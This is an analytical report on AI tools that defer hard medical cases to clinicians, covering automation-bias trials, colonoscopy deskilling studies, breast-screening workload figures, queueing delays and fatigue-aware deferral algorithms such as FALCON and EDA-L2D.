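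For declined cases, accuracy without AI is the more useful measure. In the chest X-ray study, individual radiologists working without AI recognised between 20.0% and 92.7% of diseased cases. A hospital that knew these figures for its own staff would have a better basis for assigning declined cases than years in practice.

Even an accurate measure of clinicians' skill in ordinary work can mislead if the tool declines mainly hard cases. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, of which the tool would decline 200.

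| | Correct on the 800 the tool would keep | Correct on the 200 it would decline | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 97% | 70% | 91.6% |
| Radiologist B | 93% | 82% | 90.8% |

Radiologist A has the better overall record, but the hospital should send the declined cases to Radiologist B, who would get 24 more of them right. The hospital could find this out only by testing both radiologists on declined cases.

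The test should also cover what clinicians decide to do for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. Even when they had categorised the image correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. These errors would not have shown up in a score based only on reading the image.

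Individuals also differ in ways that their background does not explain. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to judge the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation, in the form of similar images from the model's training, reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not significant. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, and neither age, clinical experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted which ones. A study of ten people could easily miss a moderate effect of experience. Even so, the average is a poor guide to how any one clinician will respond, since two agreed with the model on every image and another on only about a third.

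### Training in the use of AI

If seniority is not enough, a hospital might train its staff to question AI. A randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions.

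The physicians who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, even though doing so was optional.

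The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled. It does not show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of 72 physicians, all with AI training. Three of the six AI suggestions again contained serious errors. As a warning, one group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability score from three other language models, shown with a traffic-light colour. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

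This warning resembles a deferral notice because it marks a specific answer as doubtful. But the answer stays on the screen, and the trial did not compare the warning with hiding the answer. The trial does suggest that case-specific information can help physicians who have already had general training.

Neither trial tested the effect of long experience with one tool, from which clinicians could learn things about its deferrals that a general course on language models cannot teach. The design of Yu and colleagues' experiment also prevented them from examining whether radiologists used the AI better as they saw more cases.

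### Applying results on visible advice to declined cases

Very experienced radiologists had an advantage in the mammography experiment because they were better at resisting wrong AI answers, so the result offers little guidance on who should receive cases that arrive without an AI answer. It better supports letting the tool abstain, since the least experienced staff lost the most from wrong advice and would have the most to gain from its removal.

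The results apply more directly when a tool withholds one finding and still displays others. The remaining answers can be wrong, and inexperienced staff may be especially likely to accept them. They may also take the missing answer for a negative one, as Jabbour and colleagues suspected some clinicians did. When an AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that mammography readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A deferral notice gives no finding, so its effect should be smaller, but anyone who mistakes it for a negative result might also search less carefully.

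### The Polish colonoscopy study

The discussion so far leaves out the tool's possible effect on clinicians' skill. Bainbridge warned that skills fade without practice, which implies that clinicians' accuracy on declined cases could fall the longer a hospital uses its tool. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this deskilling, a decline in a clinician's ability to do a task independently after prolonged reliance on automation.

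The most discussed clinical evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. The software was on some days and off others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared how often 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in roughly the three months before the AI arrived and the three months afterwards.

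| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the cause was loss of skill, their experience did not prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

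However, the study had no comparison centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The same doctors performed 74% more colonoscopies in the second period, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

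The patients in the second period were more often men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also finds it unclear whether all the patients in the later group had been randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI. The decline was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

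The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, although the difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload could lower the rate both with and without the AI. Deskilling could also do this if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, so the figures can't show which explanation is right. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called it hypothesis-generating, which seems about right.

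### Does the loss last?

Two other groups found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it.

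Doctors with higher detection rates performed more of the final colonoscopies, so the last figure is weak evidence of a lasting gain. Once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. The phases also lasted long enough for these doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which might have hidden some loss of skill.

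The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study at one centre by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors with high detection rates improved, while those with low rates stayed about the same. However, the research team included developers of the software, and experience gained over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill. The editorial also contrasts this result with a decline in a Polish study, which it wrongly describes as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists". The Polish study included only experienced doctors.

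Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using the AI. Their doctors had stopped by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it on some days and with it on others. Clinicians who receive declined cases are closer to the Polish doctors' situation, since the tool still decides other cases the same day. But none of these colonoscopies was a declined case. The date determined whether the AI was on, and a doctor who knew it would be off all day could prepare to work without it.

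In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill may be an acceptable trade. Doctors who no longer search every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel surface and deciding which growths matter. They consider the trade unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Their proposals include regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. With a tool that declines some cases, the skills to preserve would be those that the declined cases require, so the audit should count these cases separately.

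### Trainees who see only the difficult cases

Trainees need to acquire skills as well as keep them. A tool that decides the easy cases could deprive them of the clear examples from which people usually learn, and of the many normal cases that show how much healthy patients vary. If a trainee's reading list had changed in the same proportions as those in the AITIC breast screening trial, 5,000 mammograms a year would have fallen to about 1,820. The number with cancer would have fallen only from 40 to 38, but the trainee would have seen nearly 3,200 fewer without cancer.

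Trainees would spend much less time on each cancer found, which some educators might welcome. But a trainee who has seen too few unusual but harmless findings may later recall healthy women for tests. Cancers would also be more than twice as common on the trainee's list as in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises the possibility that a higher proportion of cancers unconsciously shifts the point at which radiologists call an image suspicious. The trainee might then apply the wrong threshold in a clinic without the tool.

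Deferral could also help trainees learn. AHRQ mentions the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. A trainee who receives a declined case has to work out an answer, while one who sees the AI's answer on every case may only check it. The benefit would depend on the trainee finding out later whether the answer was right.

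No one appears to have measured how trainees' skills develop when a tool removes the easy cases. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy using AI with doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors later had better quality measures, but there were only six doctors, and their AI marked polyps during examinations that they performed themselves. The same is true of the inexperienced doctors in Norway, who kept their full range of patients. A direct test would randomly assign trainees to read either every case or only the declined ones, then compare the two groups on an ordinary mix of cases without AI.

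## Whether deferral reduces work or moves it

Removing the easy cases changes the work of qualified staff as well as the education of trainees. Studies usually report this change as a cut in "workload", which can mean the number of cases people read, the time they spend, the effort each case takes, or the demand on the staff who are hardest to find. AITIC's 63.6% saving, for instance, was in the number of readings.

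Suppose a radiologist has 100 chest X-rays to read. Sixty are normal and take a minute each, and the other 40 take four minutes each. If a tool decides the 60 normal films and defers the rest, the radiologist reads 60% fewer films, but reading time falls by only 27%, from 220 minutes to 160. The average film now takes four minutes instead of 2.2, with no quick ones in between. If hospital rules also send the 40 difficult films to a chest specialist, the radiologist has none of these films to read, but the specialist, who may be in shorter supply, has 160 minutes of extra work.

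### Fewer reads and more arbitration in NHS breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports several of these measures separately. The researchers used past examinations from five NHS services to model replacing the second of the two human readers with Google's AI. In this model, the AI defers only the examinations it cannot process, but its disagreements with the first reader also go to people for arbitration.

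| | Two human readers | AI as second reader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total reader time, in equivalent single reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The researchers did not time the readers. They counted each arbitration as five single reads because a 2005 British study had found averages of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a radiologist's single read. The 32% saving in the table rises to 40% if an arbitration takes as long as two single reads, and falls to 21% if it takes as long as ten. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as 25 single reads. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that total reading time would fall, but the 32% figure depends on the assumption that an arbitration takes as long as five reads.

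Examinations that the AI could not process, because of a technical failure or because they fell outside its intended use, were still read by two people. The published counts imply that about 9,000 women had such examinations. They made up 7% of everyone screened but accounted for 13% of the remaining reads before arbitration, because each examination still needed two. A service that adopted the AI would therefore still need some second readers.

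The total also doesn't show who does the work. Some services let radiographers, the staff who usually take the images, read mammograms but not arbitrate. If radiologists did all the first reads and arbitrations and radiographers did all the second reads, the AI would, on the study's figures, remove 93% of the radiographers' reading but add 14% to the radiologists', even though total time fell by 32%. If the radiographers read first and the radiologists second, the same software would give the same total saving, but the radiologists' time would fall by 57%. This difference matters in the UK, which has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, a shortfall expected to reach 40% by 2028, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

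That companion study, in which 22 readers carried out the arbitrations, found that the increase in arbitrations also depended heavily on local rules. One centre sent a case to arbitration only when the readers disagreed, and its arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%) with the AI. The other already arbitrated every recall, so its arbitrations rose only from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%). The study reports reading-time savings of 36% and 44%, but its published counts give a saving of about a third at both centres if each arbitration counts as five reads.

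Of the 8,732 cases that the readers arbitrated across both arms of the study, 8,148 (93%) involved women who had no cancer at the time or during more than three years of follow-up.

### Why arbitration rises, and when it does not

More cases go to arbitration when the AI's decisions count in place of a human reader's and differ from the ones that reader would have made. In four of the five NHS services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which probably kept disagreements down. The AI does not receive that information.

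The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* compares the change in initial reads with the change in arbitrations across studies, most of them simulations on past examinations. The table shows a selection.

| Role of the AI | Programme | Initial reads | Arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears low-risk examinations, two people read the rest | Malmö, Sweden | −49% | −28% |
| Clears low-risk and recalls high-risk examinations, one person reads the rest | Turkey | −70% | −29% |
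| Replaces the second reader | Sweden, four sites | −50% | −21% |
| Replaces the second reader, sensitive threshold | Southern Denmark | −50% | +78% |
| Replaces the second reader, stricter threshold | Southern Denmark | −50% | +38% |
| Replaces the second reader, sensitive threshold | Western Australia | −50% | +305% |
| Replaces the second reader, stricter threshold | Western Australia | −50% | +113% |

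When the AI removed examinations from the reading queue, initial reads and arbitrations both fell. When it replaced a reader, initial reads always halved, but arbitrations ranged from a fifth fewer to four times as many. The review concludes that replacing a reader may simply shift effort to arbitration. The evidence from the four Swedish sites, which tested the arrangement on new patients, is a reason to treat that conclusion as tentative.

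Requiring stronger suspicion before the AI recommends a recall reduces disputes, but a threshold that suits old images may not suit new ones. The NHS researchers also ran their AI silently on new patients at two services, using thresholds set on images from about 2016. It recommended recall for 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates were 6.7% and 10%. In a live service, most of the extra recommendations would have gone to the arbitration panel, and a panel staffed according to the historical model would have been short of people within days.

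### GEMINI: additional reviews by senior staff

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, an evaluation in the Grampian region of Scotland that measured some of this work as it happened. The analysis covered 10,889 women whose mammograms two people read in the usual way, without seeing the AI's output. If the readers cleared a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks on the screen. They reviewed 1,345 additional cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that routine reading had found.

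A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The panel's reviews were new work that nobody would otherwise have done. About 90% of them took no longer than an ordinary read, but this does not support de Vries and colleagues' conclusion that the arrangement does not increase overall reading time. Using the midpoint of each time band gives a total of roughly 12 hours of panel time, or 24 to 35 hours of senior staff time when each member's hours are counted. That is about one hour of panel time for each cancer, which seems worthwhile, but the work fell on a pool of five people with at least five years' experience.

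Much of the workload depended on the threshold. At a stricter setting, the AI would have flagged 896 cases instead of 1,345, and the panel would have recalled 45 women instead of 55 and found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the eleventh cancer therefore took 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls. If one person does each review, the stricter setting increases the number of human reads by 4% and the looser one by 6%.

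De Vries and colleagues also simulated ways to save work elsewhere. In their main proposal, the AI replaces the second reader when neither it nor the first reader finds a reason to recall the patient, and the senior panel still reviews the additional cases the AI flags. Human reads would fall by 31% with one person on the panel, 25% with two and 19% with three. The headline figure of "up to 31%" is therefore for a smaller panel than the one that found the 11 cancers.

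The 31% saving also leaves out women whose images the AI never read. The software excluded 1,260 examinations as outside its intended use, and it never received the images of another 4,992 women because an old coding error ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Across everyone in the evaluation, the saving was about 20%. The error delayed nobody because two people were already reading every mammogram. A service that had cut its second readers to match the forecast would have had to find replacements at short notice.

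### MASAI: fewer readings with the same number of meetings

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, avoided the rise in arbitration by not counting the AI's score as a reader's vote. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the examinations that scored below 10, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. They looked at the images without the AI's marks first, then turned on any marks it had provided. A difficult case went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists only if a reader asked for one. The 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse received standard double reading.

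| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Readings fell by 44.2%. The numbers of cases referred to a meeting were almost equal, although the trial's organisers had worried that radiologists reading alone would become anxious and refer more. The saving in work therefore hardly depends on how long a meeting takes. If each meeting took as much staff time as five single reads, as in the NHS model, the saving would still be about 42%.

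In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. They did not measure reading time but assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which treats every reading as equally long. The trial reserved the single-reading list for radiologists with more than two years' experience, so a programme with many junior readers might save less.

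*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It did not establish a reduction, and the "12% fewer" in news reports could easily be chance. Of the cancers that screening found or that appeared in the interval afterwards, AI-supported screening found 80.5% and standard screening 73.8%, a statistically significant difference.

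MASAI is the strongest evidence that AI can reduce human reading without moving the work to another panel, but the reduction was in second reading. Larger savings would require leaving some examinations unread by radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes one such proposal from Norway, based on 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists read only the examinations the AI classified as high-risk, human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

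### How a queue grows

Even when deferral clearly reduces the amount of work, patients can end up waiting longer, because a wait depends on how close the reviewer is to full capacity. Suppose a tool sees 20 cases an hour and sends the ones it declines to a single reviewer, who can handle 10 an hour. Suppose also that cases arrive at random, that the reviewer takes them in order, that review times vary randomly around an average of six minutes, and that the queue has had time to settle. The standard result from queueing theory is then

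mean time per case = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with capacity and arrivals in cases per hour. The mean time includes the review itself.

| Share declined | Cases reaching the reviewer per hour | Mean time per case | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 12 minutes | under 1% |
| 35% | 7 | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 45% | 9 | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 48% | 9.6 | 150 minutes | 67% |

Raising the share of cases the tool declines from 35% to 45% gives the reviewer 29% more work and triples the time each patient waits for a decision. At 50%, the queue keeps growing indefinitely. The reviewer has some idle time in every row of the table, so a manager who looked only at average workload would see no problem. A study that counted reads would not reveal the delay either, because a tool that declines 45% of cases still spares staff from reading more than half of them.

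Delays can be reduced with little extra staffing. At a 45% deferral rate, a second reviewer working at the same speed would cut the mean turnaround time from 60 minutes to about seven and a half, because two people rarely fall behind at once. Most of the benefit would probably remain if the second reviewer helped only when the queue was long.

The formula overstates the delay in a short clinic. At 45%, a queue that starts empty takes more than a day of continuous running to approach its long-run average, and an eight-hour session would end before then. The formula understates the delay if patients arrive in batches or if other duties call the reviewer away. Whether the delay matters depends on the disease. In the NHS services that ran the AI silently, its result was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after screening, while the first human read came after 2.08 days, so another hour would make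 no difference there. An extra hour could matter for a patient with sepsis.

### When the list holds only difficult or high-risk cases

The queue example and the NHS model both assume that reviewers work as fast and as accurately on declined cases as their past records suggest. Some evidence on speed comes from *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which reports that the median reading time in the German screening programme fell from 67 to 39 seconds with AI support. But those radiologists had the AI's opinion, which is missing from declined cases.

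GEMINI's short reviews suggest that experts can get through a list of cases the AI flags as suspicious quickly. More than half the dismissals came after the panel compared the images with earlier mammograms and saw no notable change, which takes an expert a few seconds. But these women were unusual because human readers had already cleared them. The reviews that led to recalls took longer, and a list of cases that are hard for both people and the AI would presumably require more of these longer reviews.

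Cases can also be quick to read but mentally demanding. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that productivity measures miss the mental work of checking a computer's output, and cites studies in which clinicians spent less time on each note but reported more fatigue. Modi writes about alerts and documentation rather than deferral, so the paper offers little more than a reason to ask reviewers how demanding their list is.

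Accuracy may change because the disease is more or less common on the new list. In MASAI's interim analysis, the high-risk list had one detected cancer for every 14 examinations, while examinations scoring 1 to 7 had one for every 5,000. A reader should therefore interpret the same faint shadow differently on the two lists. If the shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, a woman who has it has a 43% chance of cancer when one woman in 14 has the disease, and a 0.2% chance when one in 5,000 does.

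Lång and colleagues designed the trial expecting that readers who knew how common cancer was on each list would raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones. But the AI may have given an examination a high score because of a shadow that the reader also sees. A reader who becomes suspicious because of the score, and then more suspicious because of the shadow, has counted the same evidence twice.

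Detection rose while false alarms hardly changed, which is compatible with the designers' hopes. Readers also did not simply follow the score. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but in the interim analysis they recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Because readers received the score, the marks and the sorted lists together, the trial cannot isolate the effect of prevalence.

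Most women on even a high-risk list do not have cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covered 129,385 Norwegian examinations and 947 cancers, found either at screening or in the interval afterwards. Even if all 947 had been among the 5% of examinations with the highest AI scores, about 85% of that group would still have been free of cancer. Reviewers must keep dismissing suspicious-looking images without becoming so used to it that they dismiss the cancers too.

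A list of cases on which the AI is uncertain could have the opposite effect on readers, because the disease may be rarer in those cases than usual, as in the earlier pneumonia example. Staff who expect declined cases to be dangerous would then recall too many patients, while staff who had learned from experience that few of these patients are ill might miss some who are.

MASAI, GEMINI and the two NHS studies do not show how large these effects are. None gave the same readers the same difficult cases both within an ordinary list and in a separate list, and none compared the effort the two kinds of list required. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume a change in workload does not affect readers' performance. A small error in that assumption could have a large effect. If declined cases take the reviewer in the queue example seven and a half minutes each instead of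 six, capacity falls from 10 an hour to eight. At the apparently comfortable rate of 35% declined, the mean time per case then rises from 20 minutes to an hour.

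## Deferral rules that allow for tired staff

The deferral rules described so far compare the model's confidence with an estimate of human accuracy learned once, from old records. They would keep sending the same cases to a reviewer who slows down, even though this can turn a short queue into a long one. In 2026, two groups of computer scientists proposed rules that let this estimate change during a working session, so that a tool defers less to a tired reader. These rules address the objection that no clinician's accuracy is constant. Their value depends on how much accuracy changes, and the original studies show smaller and less regular changes than the two papers suggest.

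### Readers over a session and a day

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) say in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that the share of cancers radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. They cite *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), which used results from a British self-assessment scheme. In those results, performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes and did not vary significantly with the time of day. Gale later co-wrote *The time course of cancer detection performance* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2011), which describes this result as consistent with a rising threshold for calling an image suspicious. Radiologists would then miss more cancers but also raise fewer false alarms.

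The other paper, by Mou and colleagues, cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read test mammograms, a third of which showed cancer. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. It was back at 81.4% by mid-afternoon before falling again, which does not look like a steady decline. The readers' ability to find cancers did not change significantly.

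Neither study observed ordinary work. The largest one that did is *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), which covers 360 readers and more than a million women in English screening. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers flag, did not fall as readers worked through up to 200 examinations without a 20-minute break. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms, and the average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers counted cancers that appeared up to three years later, so they could identify cancers that both readers had missed. The same pattern appeared when some readers worked through their lists in reverse order, so an uneven spread of difficult cases does not explain it.

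A Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings did find a small drop in sensitivity (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*). Estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth examination to 86.9% at the hundredth, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.5%. These figures leave out cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Because nearly all the women were healthy, the share of correct readings rose from about 94.8% to 95.5% even as readers missed more cancers. Both of the new deferral methods describe a reader's state with a single accuracy figure, so this change would appear as an improvement.

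Fatigue may affect screening less than other reading because readers can set their own pace. It seems to have more effect on long shifts and at night. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of radiology residents on shifts of more than ten hours. Their reports had major discrepancies in 2% of cases in the last two hours and 1% before that. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports error rates of 2% by day and 3% by night among 32 radiology fellows. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of patients harmed but lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

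### FALCON: a fatigue curve and a counter

Zhang and colleagues' method is called FALCON (Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation). It assumes that a person's accuracy, w, depends on n, the number of cases the tool has already deferred to them in a session of L cases. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

warm-up, while n ≤ aL: w(n) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × (n / aL)²

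fatigue, after that: w(n) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + e^(k(n − bL)))

| Symbol | Meaning | First example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| w₀ | Accuracy at the start | 90% |
| w₁ | Peak accuracy | 100% |
| w₂ | Lowest accuracy | 70% |
| a | Share of the session's length at which accuracy peaks | 0.05 |
| b | Share at which half the decline has happened | 0.375 |
| k | Steepness of the decline | 0.1 |

The counter n goes up by one when the tool defers a case and stays put when the AI decides. In a session of 100 cases, the first example gives these values:

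| Cases already deferred | Modelled accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 44 | 80% |
| 60 | 73% |
| 99 | 70% |

Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be right on some cases. A rule based only on the present case would defer these to the person until they had read about 44 cases, then leave them to the AI. It would keep deferring cases on which the AI was 50% likely to be right, because even an exhausted reader gets 70% of them right.

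This rule already allows for tiredness, but it ignores the future. Each deferral uses up some of the reader's freshness, which a later case may need more. If the first 50 cases are ones on which the AI is 80% likely to be right, and the last 50 are ones on which it is only 50% likely, the same curve gives the following results:

| | Decide each case on its own | Save the reader for the last 50 |
|---|---|---|
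| Cases deferred | 95 | 50 |
| Correct on the first 50 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
| Correct on the last 50 | 36.2 | 45.4 |
| Total correct | 81.6 | 85.4 |

The second plan is less accurate in the first half of the session but more accurate overall, and it sends the reader 45 fewer cases. In real use, the later cases are unknown, so FALCON uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn from many simulated sessions how much of the reader's freshness is usually worth saving. At each case it receives the image and the counter, chooses the AI or the reader, and earns a point if the final answer is right. Each training session uses a different fatigue curve, with values drawn at random from set ranges, so that the finished tool needs no measurements of the reader it works with.

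FALCON also trains under an upper and a lower limit on the share of cases that go to people. For a coverage of about 40%, for example, the limits are 55% and 65%. If the tool defers too many cases during training, a penalty on each deferral grows until it defers fewer. A second penalty grows if it defers too few, until it defers more. The limits apply to the average session, so a particular reader can still get more than the upper limit.

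Limits of this kind are older than fatigue models. The animal-spotting system in the first section capped the share of photographs that went to volunteers. Zhang and colleagues also cite methods from 2025 and 2026 that control coverage or divide work among several experts. These methods can stop a tool from overloading people, but they don't account for how tired a person may be after many cases.

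Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON against four learning-to-defer methods that assume constant human accuracy, including Mozannar and Sontag's. The scores below are accuracies averaged over all levels of coverage, from a person deciding every case to the AI deciding every case.

| Images | Best of the four other methods | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue slides (Chaoyang) | 83.2 | 84.1 |
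| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Microscope images of collagen fibres (MiceBone) | 84.6 | 86.1 |

FALCON's lead depends on how fast people tire. In another test on the everyday objects, every method was trained on the same fatigue curve it was tested on. FALCON led by 5.0 points when the simulated expert tired rapidly, but by only 0.8 when the expert stayed above 80% accuracy. With that steady expert, splitting the work between person and AI didn't improve results under any method.

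### EDA-L2D: learning from recent results

Mou and colleagues do not assume any particular curve. Their method, EDA-L2D (Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer), adds time to the standard rule:

r\*(x, t) = 1 if P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x), and 0 otherwise

Here t is the case's position in the session, and m_t is the answer the expert would give at that point. The model's term has no t because the model does not tire. The same X-ray could therefore go to a radiologist at nine in the morning and stay with the AI at six in the evening. Adding t changes the decision on a case only if the expert's accuracy is above the model's confidence at some points in the session and below it at others.

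One version of EDA-L2D learns a separate deferral setting for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from case to case and takes as an input whether the expert's last known answer was right. That result is available for every case during training, but in use it is available only for deferred cases, because the expert doesn't answer the others. When the AI decides a case, the network keeps the last observed result, or a fixed starting value if no case has been deferred yet.

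Mou and colleagues acknowledge that once a system stops deferring to someone, it cannot detect when that person recovers. They suggest occasionally deferring a case to that person to check, as some other learning systems do. In a hospital, this would mean sending a patient's case to a clinician whom the system currently rates as less reliable than the AI, partly to collect data.

Mou and colleagues compared EDA-L2D with standard learning to defer, which does not account for time. They did not test it against FALCON, although they used FALCON's warm-up and fatigue curve in one experiment. The table shows the recurrent version of EDA-L2D. The X-ray scores are areas under the curve, as in the auditor study.

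| Task | Simulated expert | Standard method | EDA-L2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | Crowd worker 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| | Crowd worker 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| | Crowd worker 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Residents, general | 0.792 | 0.836 |
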